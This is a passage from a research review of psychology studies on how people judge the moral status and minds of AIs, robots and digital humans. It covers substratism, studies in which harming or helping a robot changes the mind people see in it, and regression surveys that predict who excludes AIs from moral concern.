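Participants thought the digital human was considerably more intelligent than the chimpanzee, but that harming it was only about half as bad. Their harm ratings were more closely related to how much they thought a being could suffer than to how intelligent they thought it was. In a regression that included both perceived capacities, each additional point of suffering was associated with a harm rating 0.65 points higher, compared with 0.12 for each additional point of intelligence. The regression controlled for which being participants were rating and combined their answers from before and after the conversation.

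Individual ratings varied a lot around these averages. The standard deviation of the suffering ratings was 36.5 for digital humans, about twice as large as for chimpanzees. Since the average for digital humans was near the middle of the 100-point scale, many people must have rated them close to one end or the other.

### Doubt about sentience or bias against silicon

Allen and Caviola attribute the low concern for digital humans primarily to doubt that they could be sentient, and less to bias against digital beings as such ("pure substratism"). They add that more research is needed to separate the two. The difference matters in practice because evidence that machines can suffer may persuade people who doubt it, but it won't help with people who would disregard the suffering anyway.

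The regression and the conversations both partly support Allen and Caviola's view. In the conversations, participants wrote mostly about the ability of chimpanzees or digital humans to suffer. After four rounds with the model, people who had discussed digital humans rated digital humans' capacity to suffer 10 points higher and the badness of harming them 12.5 points higher. However, the model argued for moral status as well as sentience, and participants may have raised their ratings because they could tell that the researchers expected them to.

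The published numbers are also consistent with a substantial effect of pure substratism. Digital humans scored 33.6 points lower than chimpanzees on suffering. At 0.65 points of harm for each point of suffering, this predicts a gap of about 22 points in the harm ratings. The digital humans' greater intelligence should reduce that gap to between 19 and 20 points. The actual gap was 39.5 points, so perceived suffering and intelligence account for about half of it.

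That half is probably an underestimate, because people answer sliders imprecisely and such random error shrinks a coefficient. If each point of suffering actually added a full point of harm, doubt about sentience could explain about 34 of the 39.5 points. The doubt could therefore account for anywhere from half to most of the difference. The remainder may come from fondness for chimpanzees or a belief that a simulation can be restored after harm, rather than from bias against silicon.

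It is also unclear how to interpret participants' doubt. They rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 53.7 points immediately after reading that it equaled a human's, though a literal reading of the description would mean a rating of 100.

They may have had reasonable doubts about the claim. According to the description, the simulation has the same experiences as a human because it has the same mechanisms. A person can accept that the mechanisms are the same and still reject the claim about experiences, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Philosophers disagree about this too. Caviola cites a survey in which only 33% of them endorsed functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Rejecting functionalism doesn't rule out computers that feel, but it removes the most direct argument that an exact simulation must feel.

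An answer on the slider could express either a probability or an amount. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a digital human suffers exactly as a person does, and a 50% chance that it feels nothing, might reasonably answer 50, and might then answer 50 for harm as well. This person would show no substratism, despite giving the digital human half the score of a biological one.

Other experts are more confident that digital minds are possible. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey Caviola conducted with Brad Saad, thought that computers capable of subjective experience could exist in principle. Caviola gives the median probability as 90% in the transcript of PRISM's podcast *A Future with Digital Minds?*. Skeptical experts suggested that experience might need a biological substrate, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule out digital minds.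 The survey had only 67 participants, and researchers who already believe in digital minds may be more likely to study them, although Caviola says that a survey of AI researchers recruited in another way gave similar answers. Specialists still disagree, so an average of 53.7 is not an absurd response.

Perhaps participants didn't take in the premise, or couldn't keep it in mind. The intelligence ratings help to check this. An exact simulation of a human would be as intelligent as the human, and few people doubt that computers can be intelligent, yet digital humans scored 76.6 for intelligence. Careless reading, or picturing something more like an ordinary computer, may explain this and some of the shortfall in suffering. Chimpanzees also scored 12.7 points below a human on suffering, despite being described as equal. But the digital humans' shortfall in suffering was 46.3 points, about twice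 their shortfall in intelligence, so general resistance to the descriptions seems too weak to explain all of it.

In Study 5 by De Freitas and colleagues, participants rated a perfectly humanlike robot about as easy to imagine as a human employee (7.71 against 7.86 out of 10). This is only limited evidence that people can reason from such a premise, because picturing a robot that looks and talks like a person is much easier than picturing what it feels, if anything.

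People may also deny that AIs can suffer because of a bias. Caring about digital humans could be expensive, and Caviola suggests that people may dismiss AI sentience partly to avoid the consequences, as they have denied that the animals they eat have minds. A person could then sincerely say "I just don't think it can suffer" and still be expressing a prejudice. De Freitas and colleagues similarly argue that people deny robots human qualities when it suits them, and they tested this by describing robots that die doing hazardous work.

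Caviola takes the low ratings for digital humans as evidence that many people believe only biological beings can feel. This is a belief about the effects of a substrate, and it makes people treat digital beings as less important even if they value digital suffering as much as any other suffering. Whether it counts as substratism is debatable. It is more useful to ask whether people would give up the belief if they had good evidence against it.

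Ali Ladak and Caviola came close to testing this in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola describes the main one in the podcast. More than 1,000 people in the United States imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a video call. She was warm and a little shy, and she talked about her life and dreams. Participants then learned that she was an AI. They rated the extent to which Emma had real feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human on the same scale.

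Emma scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT, which was at about 10. The ant was at about 45. Other groups read descriptions that added more and more reasons to believe in her feelings:

- All experts agree that Emma is conscious.
- The participant also talks to her every day for a year and forms a strong emotional bond.
- She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain, with every neuron and synapse simulated.
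- She also has a robotic body that nobody can tell apart from a human one.

Each addition raised Emma's rating a little, and with all four, it matched the ant's. In the last version, she is a childhood friend. Surgeons gradually replace her neurons with chips that do the same job, and at each step she reports that she feels the same. This version had the largest effect, raising her rating above the ant's, though it was still closer to the ant's than to the chimpanzee's.

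These ratings are hard to explain as cautious doubt. A person who gives an exact copy of a human brain even odds of feeling what a human feels should rate it at about 50, above the ant. The average was lower because many participants rated Emma extremely low whatever they read, while many others rated her high. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* reports that 44% of participants believed AI can never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. People who are certain that machines can't feel will reject any description of a machine that feels, even one in which every expert disagrees with them. Their view may come from a sincere belief in the soul, but they are much more confident than the science justifies.

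In *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, Sabine summarizes a finding that people would rather protect one biological human than about 1,000 exact digital copies. This finding also fits badly with modest doubt.

The result for the childhood friend, however, suggests that material isn't the only thing that affects people's judgments. She ends up with a chip for a brain, yet people saw more feeling in her than in the other Emmas. She keeps her biological body, but that probably isn't the main reason. Caviola describes another version of Emma with a biological body and a chip containing an exact replica of a human brain, and people rated her about level with the ant. Having once been human, or having a long history with the participant, seems to raise the ratings. These experiments measured perceived consciousness, so they don't show how much people would care about an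 Emma whose feelings they fully accepted.

People are also less dismissive when the question is abstract. Caviola cites a survey of 750 US citizens whose median estimate was a 50% chance that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2050. The public therefore seems open to conscious machines in general, even though it rates Emma as less able to feel than an ant. This counts against the idea that most people reject machine sentience on principle. It fits better with difficulty imagining that a particular machine has feelings, or with reluctance to grant feelings to one that might then make demands on them.

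### A design that could separate the explanations

In the Corion experiments, Pauketat and colleagues measured participants' moral concern for the AI and how sentient they thought it was. But Corion was always an AI, so the experiments could not show whether people would care more about a biological being with the same feelings.

A researcher could compare a digital copy of a person with a biological copy grown in a laboratory. Both would be artificial and have the same memories, and neither would have a backup. Without these controls, participants might prefer the biological being because it has a natural origin or because nobody can restore it. The experiment should also specify the harm, such as an hour of severe pain, because deleting a program and hurting it raise different questions.

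Participants would then estimate the probability that each copy can feel pain and, separately, how intense the pain would be if it can. They would next judge how bad it is to cause the pain, first given their own beliefs and then assuming that both copies certainly feel it equally. A participant who doubts only that the digital copy is sentient might rate harm to it at 50 out of 100 at first and at 100 under the assumption. A participant who still rated it at 70 under the assumption, while rating harm to the biological copy at 100, would be much better evidence of pure substratism than any of the studies above.

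Researchers need to check separately whether participants accept the premise. They could first ask what the description said about each copy's feelings, then ask what participants themselves think. Participants who get the first question wrong have misread the text, while those who get it right but disagree with the description have a doubt about sentience, which may or may not be reasonable.

To test whether that doubt is self-serving, the researcher could tell some participants that protecting beings that can suffer would make a service they use more expensive, and tell others that it would cost them nothing. Motivated reasoning would be a likely cause if the higher price made people less likely to believe that the digital copy feels pain but had no such effect for the biological copy, since price is not evidence about consciousness.

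A simpler approach would be to take an existing study and keep only the participants who rated a digital human's capacity to suffer at 100. Allen and Caviola have published their data, so anyone could check how bad those participants thought it was to harm a digital human. A low average would be striking, but a high one would be less informative, because people who readily accept that a simulation can suffer may also be unusually sympathetic to machines.

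## Experiments in which treatment changes the mind people see

Researchers usually assume that people first see a mind in something and then care about it. According to *Robots As Intentional Agents*, mind perception "determines whether moral rights are granted to others." In the Corion experiments, describing an AI as sentient increased moral concern, which supports this order. But the way people treat a machine, or see somebody else treat it, can also change how much mind they think it has, so perceived mind is partly a result of moral judgment as well as a cause of it.

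### Helping a robot

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people, mostly young acquaintances of the research team, to imagine visiting a relative whose household robot has broken down. The robot, HK-12, used to clean and play with the children, but now only waves its arms. In one version, the participant worries about HK-12 and repairs it with a screwdriver. In another, the participant moves it to the next room. In the other two, the relative repairs or moves the robot while the participant watches.

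Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = 0.004; chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference). They also agreed more strongly that it has moral rights (p = 0.039) and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. Imagining that a relative repaired it had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

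The evidence is only suggestive. Each version had about 32 readers, and a single question measured pleasure. When Tanibe and colleagues averaged the ratings for all the capacities for feeling, the effect of repairing the robot was no longer significant (p = 0.087).

Being the helper seems to affect how much mind people see in the robot. The repaired robot works and the relocated one is still broken, but if that explained the difference, the relative's repair should have had the same effect, and it did not. In the story, helpers had also worried about HK-12, so the cause may be the imagined concern rather than the repair.

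Tanibe and colleagues propose that helping a robot leads people to see it as capable of pleasure, which leads them to grant it rights. A mediation test is consistent with this, with an indirect effect somewhere between 0.09 and 0.66 points on a six-point scale. But the result would be much the same if helping first made people care about the robot and they then saw it as more capable of pleasure.

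### Harming a robot

In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments in which people saw more mind in a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when somebody intentionally harmed it. The robot, George, could detect and display emotions. Participants read either that its caretaker regularly oils its circuits or that he regularly stabs its sensors with a scalpel because he envies its creator. The stabbing made George seem more capable of pain and of other mental states. Accidental harm did not have the same effect.

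The explanation comes from the theory that people understand a wrong as one mind hurting another. Stabbing George looks wrong, so people infer that somebody is suffering, and George is the only candidate. Ward said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* that "morality creates minds," not the other way around.

Marieke Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people, in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. They also added a version of George without emotional abilities. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

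| Experiment and robot | Pain, oiled | Pain, stabbed | Overall mind, oiled | Overall mind, stabbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simulates emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| 1, no emotions | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 2, simulates emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
| 2, no emotions | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

The effect on pain replicated but was smaller than in the original experiments, and the effect on mind in general did not replicate. Participants also condemned the stabbing while mostly denying that George could feel it. In the first experiment, they rated the stabbing 2.33 and the oiling 5.14 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right).

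Wieringa and colleagues suggest that harming a robot affects how much mind people see in it in two ways, which cancel out. People see pain, and hence more mind, but the harm also makes them deny the robot a mind. When the researchers controlled for perceived pain, they found that harm had a negative effect on perceived mind.

However, this pattern would also appear if harm changed only the answers about pain. Controlling for pain means comparing people who gave the same pain rating. If the stabbing raises pain ratings, somebody who gives a stabbed George a 3 is probably less inclined to see minds in machines than somebody who gives an oiled George a 3. Harm would then seem to reduce perceived mind even if it didn't. The overall effect of harm on perceived mind, which doesn't depend on this comparison, was close to zero in both experiments.

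*Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) used pictures instead of stories. Each of 253 participants saw a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, and a hand that either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. Participants attributed more mind to burned faces on average, while the object in the hand made no significant difference. But the burn raised the robot's mind ratings by less than 0.3 points out of 7, and the largest increase, 1.3 points, was for the human face with the flower. The experiment was probably too small to show whether the burn affected robots and humans differently.

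The increase for human faces is surprising, because Ward and colleagues had found in a fifth experiment that harm reduces the mind people see in a conscious person. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* reports that participants who read about a woman saw her as less aware and less able to feel pain when her boss physically abused her than when he did not.

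### The meat paradox

Most people like animals but also eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease the resulting discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, by deciding that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea in three studies with Australian students.

In the first study, meat eaters rated 32 animals. They tended to see less mind in the animals they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −0.42). This could simply mean that people avoid eating animals with more developed minds.

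In the second study, 66 meat eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep after reading that one would move to another paddock to graze and the other would go to an abattoir. Ratings averaged 4.30 out of 7 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one going to the abattoir. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 959 people and found a slightly smaller difference, 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40. In both versions, everyone rated the grazing animal first, so some of the drop could come from answering the same questions twice.

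The third study makes that less likely, and it is the best evidence that the denial is motivated. Students rated a cow or a sheep and later wrote an essay about how meat from the other animal reaches the supermarket. Some had that meat in front of them and expected to taste it afterwards, while others expected to taste an apple. They then rated the animal they had written about. The average rating fell from 4.31 for the first animal to 4.03 for the second among those expecting meat, but hardly changed among those expecting an apple (4.40 and 4.38). Both groups had thought about meat production, but only the first expected to eat meat. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study.

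Moral concern may fall before perceived mind does. In the earlier beef jerky experiment (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*), eating beef lowered the moral status people gave a cow, but it lowered the cow's perceived capacity for suffering only indirectly.

### Robots that die in mines

De Freitas and colleagues applied the idea to robots in their preregistered Study 6. All participants read about a robot that people cannot tell apart from a human, "both physically and mentally," and watched a video in which a realistic AI-generated figure introduced itself as the robot. One group read nothing more. Another read that people send these robots into places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damage leads to an early and inevitable death. To test whether merely mentioning death affects the answers,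 a third group read that the robots' parts wear out over time until the robots die.

Participants then rated whether the robot would understand when someone is harming it, grasp what wear and tear means for its existence, and contemplate its own well-being. These questions were adapted from Bratanova's (2011) animal research. On the same page, participants rated how wrong it would be to harm the robot, let it die, exploit it or override its will. The table shows average ratings out of 100 for the 519 of 600 recruits who passed a comprehension check.

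| | No further information | Wears out and dies | Dies from hazardous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehends harm | 47.2 | 48.6 | 40.1 |
| Moral concern | 51.1 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

Death alone made no significant difference. Deadly work lowered ratings of both moral concern and comprehension of harm, and moral concern fell by about twice as many points. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people deny the robot's comprehension to avoid discomfort about exploiting it, which reduces their concern. But in their mediation analysis, lower comprehension accounted for only 4 to 5 of the 14 to 16 points of lost concern. Participants also answered both sets of questions together, so some may have cared less first and denied comprehension afterwards.

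It is also doubtful that discomfort was the cause. The participants weren't sending anyone into a mine and gained nothing from the work, unlike the students with roast beef in front of them. They may have reasoned that a society would choose robots for this job only if it had reason to believe the robots wouldn't mind. They may also have thought that losing robots is acceptable if it spares human miners, which would lower their moral concern without changing perceived mind.

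### When perceived mind should rise or fall

These results are easier to reconcile if people adjust how much mind they see in a victim to fit what they have done or what they approve of. Somebody who reads about Dr. Richardson has no reason to resist the thought that George suffers, and it supports their disapproval. If people about to eat lamb thought that the animal could suffer, they would have to stop or feel guilty. Harm should therefore raise perceived mind among people who condemn it and lower it among people who benefit from it or accept it. Helpers have a reason to believe that the robot can enjoy their help, since otherwise their kindness was wasted. This could be why repairing HK-12 had an effect only on people who imagined doing it themselves.

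How far treatment can change the mind people see also depends on how much they saw at the start. Participants saw hardly any capacity for pain in George, so their ratings could not fall much further. People already see so much mind in an ordinary woman like Sharon that there is little room for an increase. The perfectly humanlike robots in Study 6 began near the middle of the scale, so their ratings could rise or fall.

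If this explanation is right, when someone hits a robot, onlookers should see more mind in it and the person who hit it should see less. None of these experiments tested that. The game in which people could harm GPT-4o for a small bonus would be a good way to test it. Researchers could ask players before and after the game how much the AI can suffer, and ask spectators with no money at stake the same questions.

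### What a correlation can hide

If a survey finds that people who see more mind in robots also care more about them, perceived mind may be causing the concern, but the two may also be correlated partly because both depend on how people treat robots. People who look after a robot may come to see more mind in it and care more about it, while people who work robots until they break may come to see less mind in them and care less. Treatment could also weaken the correlation. If people pity an abused robot but see less mind in it, as they did with Sharon, concern rises while perceived mind falls.

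The treatment effects found so far are too small to explain much of a strong correlation. If half the people in a survey had read about the deadly mines, and comprehension of harm and moral concern were otherwise unrelated, differences as large as those in Study 6 would produce a correlation of only about 0.03. Years of owning or using a robot might have a larger effect than reading one paragraph about mines. The calculation also can't rule out a large effect of concern itself on the mind people see, because none of these experiments varied concern separately from treatment.

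Correlations also depend on whether researchers compare beings or people. In Jacobs and colleagues' animal ratings, an animal's average perceived mind correlated at 0.83 with how wrong it seemed to eat it. Across the 959 participants, how much mind a person saw in animals correlated at only 0.24 with how wrong they thought it was to eat them. Averaging hundreds of answers for each animal removes most of the disagreement between individuals. The 2007 survey that linked experience to rights also compared beings, so it is poor evidence that people who see more feeling in robots than others do will also care more about robots.

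People who were more willing to eat animals saw only very slightly less mind in them (a correlation of −0.06). This is some evidence against the idea that habitual meat eaters generally deny animal minds, although the sample excluded vegetarians, who have the least reason to deny them.

Experiments that assign participants a description of a mind avoid the problem of causal direction, because participants' earlier concern cannot determine which description they read. The modest effects of sentience in the Corion experiments are therefore better evidence of how much perceived mind affects concern than any survey correlation.

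## Surveys that test many predictors together

Because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as being a science fiction fan or believing in spirits, they measure many such traits in the same people and use a regression to see which ones still predict moral concern with the others held fixed.

Pauketat and Anthis ran the first broad test of this kind in 2021. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific and analyzed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. These participants had an average age of 34 and leaned liberal, with a mean of 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). They typically used AI or came across it in the media a few times a year.

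Participants first read that "robots/AI" could mean computer programs or virtual copies of human brains as well as physical robots. They then answered questions about 16 psychological predictors, which Pauketat and Anthis had sorted into five groups:

- Perspective: how much people plan for the future, and how abstractly they think.
- Relational: social dominance orientation, and identifying as a science fiction fan ("I am glad to be a sci-fi fan").
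- Expansive: human-centered norms among the people who matter to them, the tendency to anthropomorphize, global citizenship, openness to experience and techno-animism.
- Technological: affinity for technology, substratism, how much humans and AIs seem to overlap, realistic threat and identity threat.
- Affective: positive and negative emotions toward AIs.

Techno-animism is the belief that technology can have a spirit, a life force or some degree of personhood. Scholars have used the idea to explain attitudes to robots in Japan, where they trace techno-animism to Shinto beliefs and the building of humanlike social robots. Pauketat and Anthis knew of no earlier study that had measured it in adults. They measured it with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit."

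Perceived mind is not on this list because Pauketat and Anthis treated it as an outcome, a form of moral consideration, rather than a predictor. Their survey therefore can't show whether substratism or techno-animism would still predict concern among people who see the same amount of mind in AIs.

### The model for moral exclusion

The clearest results came from a measure of moral exclusion. Participants rated three statements, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too," and the researchers reversed the scores so that a higher number means less moral concern. The average was 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, so this liberal sample leaned on average toward excluding AIs from moral concern.

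Pauketat and Anthis entered demographics into the regression first, followed by the five groups of predictors in the order above. Demographics explained 13% of the variance in moral exclusion. The perspective predictors added nothing, the relational ones added 11 percentage points, the expansive ones 21, the technological ones 20 and the emotions 5, bringing the total to 70%.

The table shows standardized coefficients for seven of the predictors, alongside the results for perceived mind in future AIs. A minus sign in the exclusion column means that people who scored higher on the predictor excluded AIs less.

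| Predictor | Step | Moral exclusion of AIs | Mind seen in future AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction fan identity | 3 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Techno-animism | 4 | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Human-centered norms | 4 | 0.15 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Anthropomorphism | 4 | −0.07 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| Substratism | 5 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Human–AI overlap | 5 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Positive emotions | 6 | −0.29 | 0.19 |

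Substratism had the largest coefficient. People one standard deviation higher in substratism scored about 0.8 points higher on the seven-point exclusion scale than people who matched them on all the other predictors entered by that step.

The coefficients are hard to rank because each one comes from the step at which its predictor entered the model. The coefficient for science fiction identity controls for demographics, the perspective predictors and social dominance orientation, but not for techno-animism, substratism or emotions. If science fiction fans are also more inclined to see a spirit in machines, that coefficient includes whatever predictive power the two traits share. Positive emotions entered last and could only predict variation that 14 earlier psychological predictors and a full set of demographics had left unexplained, so a coefficient of −0.29 at that step is arguably more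 impressive than one of −0.36 at step 3.

The invented example of 200 people and a household robot shows how much the order in which predictors enter can matter. Reading science fiction explains 9% of the variance in concern if it enters first, but less than 1% if it enters after perceived feeling. The total variance explained is 21% either way. Pauketat and Anthis put general traits before attitudes to technology because they think the attitudes build on the traits, a reasonable assumption that the data can't confirm.

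Some of the 70% also reflects overlap between the questions. Anyone who agrees with the substratism item "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" can hardly also say that fairness applies fully to AIs. The index of positive emotions includes respect and compassion, and a person who feels compassion for AIs already has something close to moral concern. Being a science fiction fan is a more informative predictor because a person can enjoy the genre without holding any particular view on how to treat machines.

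Some people's tendency to agree with any questionnaire item could also distort the results. These people would score high on techno-animism and science fiction identity but low on exclusion, because all three exclusion items were worded in favor of AIs. The tendency would therefore exaggerate the links between those two predictors and lower exclusion. It would shrink the coefficient for substratism, because five of the six substratism items were worded against AIs. The link between substratism and exclusion may therefore be even stronger than 0.48, although some of it still comes from similar wording.

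### Outcomes that were harder to predict

The same predictors explained 44% of the variance in how much mind participants expected future AIs to have. Substratism was again among the strongest predictors. People who scored high on it expected future AIs to have less mind, so the scale may measure some doubt about machine minds as well as bias.

The model explained only 17% of the variance in general moral expansiveness. Participants had placed 12 entities in circles of moral concern, and only two, a robot and an AI, were artificial, so it isn't surprising that attitudes to technology predicted little. The best predictors were global citizenship (0.23) and a tendency to think abstractly (0.19).

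Even the 17% for moral expansiveness is an overstatement. The regression had 30 predictors, counting the demographic categories, for 282 people, and 30 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 11% of the variance. Adjusted R², which corrects for this, was 7%. The correction made much less difference to perceived mind (37%) and moral exclusion (66%).

Participants could also give away any part of a $2 bonus. They gave 29 cents on average, and the model explained 19% of the variance. This was the only outcome that involved real money, but it is a poor measure of concern for AI because the two most popular recipients were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The model explained much more of the variance in support for AI rights policies (63%) and willingness to campaign for AI rights (66%), neither of which cost participants anything.

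### Why the tendency to anthropomorphize predicted so little

The tendency to anthropomorphize had a coefficient of only −0.07, though experiments had given good reason to expect a large role for it. Yang and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that robots with more human-like features draw more empathy, protection and moral concern, and a human-like body added 16 percentage points in the conjoint experiment. The tendency to anthropomorphize did significantly predict two other outcomes, the mind people saw in current AIs and how much they valued those AIs' feelings.

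These findings are compatible because experimenters change the machine and compare average reactions, while a survey about "robots/AI" in general keeps the machine constant and compares people. A human-like face could raise everybody's concern by the same amount without affecting who cares more than whom.

The questionnaire may also have been too broad. It comes from *Who Sees Human?* (2010), which reports that the trait predicts moral care and concern for an agent. Pauketat and Anthis used eight of its items, which covered animals as well as machines, including one on how much a cheetah experiences emotions. If someone is sure that cheetahs feel fear and that computers feel nothing, their score would be a poor guide to their view of AI.

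Two later analyses used only items about machines, with mixed results. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyzed forecasts from 2,401 US adults about a world in which sentient AIs are widespread, such as how cruelly people would treat them and how important it would be to reduce the share of unhappy ones. Anthropomorphism predicted all six forecasts, with coefficients from 0.12 to 0.21, while techno-animism predicted five. But these forecasts don't directly measure moral concern, since someone can expect cruelty without objecting to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), by the same three researchers, examined moral concern itself and found anthropomorphism a weaker and less consistent predictor than techno-animism.

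Another possibility is that the tendency to anthropomorphize overlapped with techno-animism. The two traits entered the 2021 regression at the same step, so each coefficient measures one trait's association with moral exclusion while holding the other constant. In the analysis of forecasts, the traits had a correlation of 0.75. If they overlapped nearly as much in the earlier survey, the tendency to anthropomorphize could be clearly related to moral exclusion on its own and still add little once techno-animism was included. The estimate for anthropomorphism is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about −0.18, a modest association, to slightly above zero.

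Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the trait may matter more when a person deals with one particular robot. In *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023), 180 people followed instructions from a robot on video to complete an online task. Some saw the humanoid Pepper and others the more technical-looking Panda. Some read that the robot was called Charlie and had enjoyed playing board games with its robot friends, while others read a list of its specifications. Afterwards they could sign a petition for the robot, write in a guestbook for it or leave.

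Neither the robot's appearance nor the story significantly affected empathy or what participants chose to do. However, participants' own tendency to anthropomorphize did seem to matter for empathy. The conjoint experiment and the 2021 survey together would suggest the opposite. The finding supports the idea that the trait matters more when people deal with a single robot, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and people can feel empathy for a robot without thinking that its interests count.

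The trait explains little even for single robots. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robots as pets, scores on the same questionnaire accounted for about 6% of the variance in how alive the robots seemed and 4% of the variance in how receptive people were to robot companions.

### Which rights people would grant a robot

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, tested fewer kinds of predictor but asked about more specific forms of treatment. They surveyed 200 people from the United States in 2020, and 97 from Europe and 142 from Asia in 2021. Participants rated how strongly they would favor or oppose 20 rights for robots. Most of these were adapted from human rights treaties. The right to food became access to energy, the right to health became updates and maintenance, and the right to education became the development of new capabilities.

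Participants also rated how convincing they found 21 reasons for granting rights. For each one, they had to suppose that robots had some feature, such as the ability to feel pain or use language. Finally, they rated what robots can do or will be able to do.

Factor analysis split the rights into two kinds. "Robot rights" covered energy, updates, self-development, data processing, a fair trial and freedom from abuse. "Sociopolitical rights" included voting, owning property, fair wages and not being permanently terminated. The reasons also formed two sets. One was mostly about cognition, such as learning and paying attention. The other, which De Graaf and colleagues called compassion reasons, was mostly about feelings and conscience.

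They then used the ratings of rights and reasons to sort participants into three groups. The table shows averages on seven-point scales.

| | Everyone | Most willing (99 people) | Middle (245) | Least willing (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rights | 5.02 | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Sociopolitical rights | 3.47 | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |
| Compassion reasons | 4.62 | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Cognition reasons | 3.73 | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
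| Robots can interact | 5.77 | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |
| Robots can think | 4.02 | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Robots can feel | 2.67 | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |

People found feelings a better reason for rights than cognition, but feelings were also what they least expected robots to have. Much of the reluctance to let robots vote or own property may therefore come from doubt that robots will ever have the qualities that would justify these rights. The least willing group doesn't quite fit this explanation, because they rejected the compassion reasons too (2.47), even though the questions told them to suppose that robots could feel. Perhaps some of them couldn't take that idea seriously, much as many people refused to believe that Emma, the imaginary AI colleague, had feelings.

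Other evidence suggests that the public doesn't put feelings very far above intelligence. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public rated how much various capacities would add to an AI's claim to moral consideration. The public rated emotions above intelligence by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was about three times as large among the AI researchers.

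De Graaf and colleagues ran separate regressions in each group to see which beliefs went with granting rights. In the middle group, by far the largest, the belief that robots can feel was the only predictor of support for sociopolitical rights (coefficient 0.44). In the other two groups, the strongest predictor was the belief that robots can think (0.42 among the most willing and 0.54 among the least willing). For robot rights, the belief that robots can interact with the world predicted support in the most willing and middle groups. The models explained 14% to 41% of the variance.

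These regressions are weaker evidence than the differences between the groups. The researchers used a stepwise procedure, which keeps whichever predictors fit best and so tends to pick up flukes. Oddly, in the most willing group, people who found the cognition reasons more convincing supported sociopolitical rights slightly less. The researchers had also formed the groups partly from the ratings of rights, which left little variation within each group to explain. But the groups also differed sharply in their beliefs about what robots can do, which the researchers had not used to form the groups.

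Support for robot rights may also be weak evidence of moral concern. A person can agree that a robot should receive updates for the same reason that a car should get oil changes. De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read these items as operating requirements, and suggest that people may have seen abuse of a robot as property damage.

Imagining a more human-looking robot apparently made no difference. When asked what a robot looks like, 61% of participants picked one of the two most human-like pictures, but their choice correlated only with the belief that robots can interact, and only weakly (0.18).

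Americans were more common in the most willing group, Asians in the middle group and Europeans in the least willing group. De Graaf and colleagues think it is too early to attribute these differences to culture, since the samples also differed in age and education.

### One-time surveys in a changing field

Both surveys are cross-sectional (they measured each person once), so they can't show whether science fiction makes people care about robots or whether people who already care about robots seek out science fiction. Surveying the same people again after some years would help, and so would assigning some of them to read stories about robots.

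The evidence on experience with AI is also ambiguous. In the AIMS survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,232 US adults in late 2021, owning a robot or AI device predicted none of the six measures of moral consideration, while a score for exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five. The researchers suggest that narratives may shape opinion more than ownership does. But the exposure score averaged two questions, one of which asked how often people interact with AI devices that respond to them, so these interactions could explain the result just as well.

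Better statistics can partly deal with the overlap between predictors. *Toward a predictive model of moral concern* (2026) describes a plan to use machine learning on data from 800 US participants to test together all the predictors its authors could find in earlier research on moral concern. This should rank the predictors more fairly than entering them in a chosen order, but it won't show which ones cause moral concern.

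The 2021 results also describe people who had little contact with AI, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that perceived mind and concern for AI welfare both rose between 2021 and 2023. Some of the associations could well be different now, although averages can rise without changing which people care most. Pauketat and Anthis asked whether being a science fiction fan would still matter once advanced AI became part of ordinary life.

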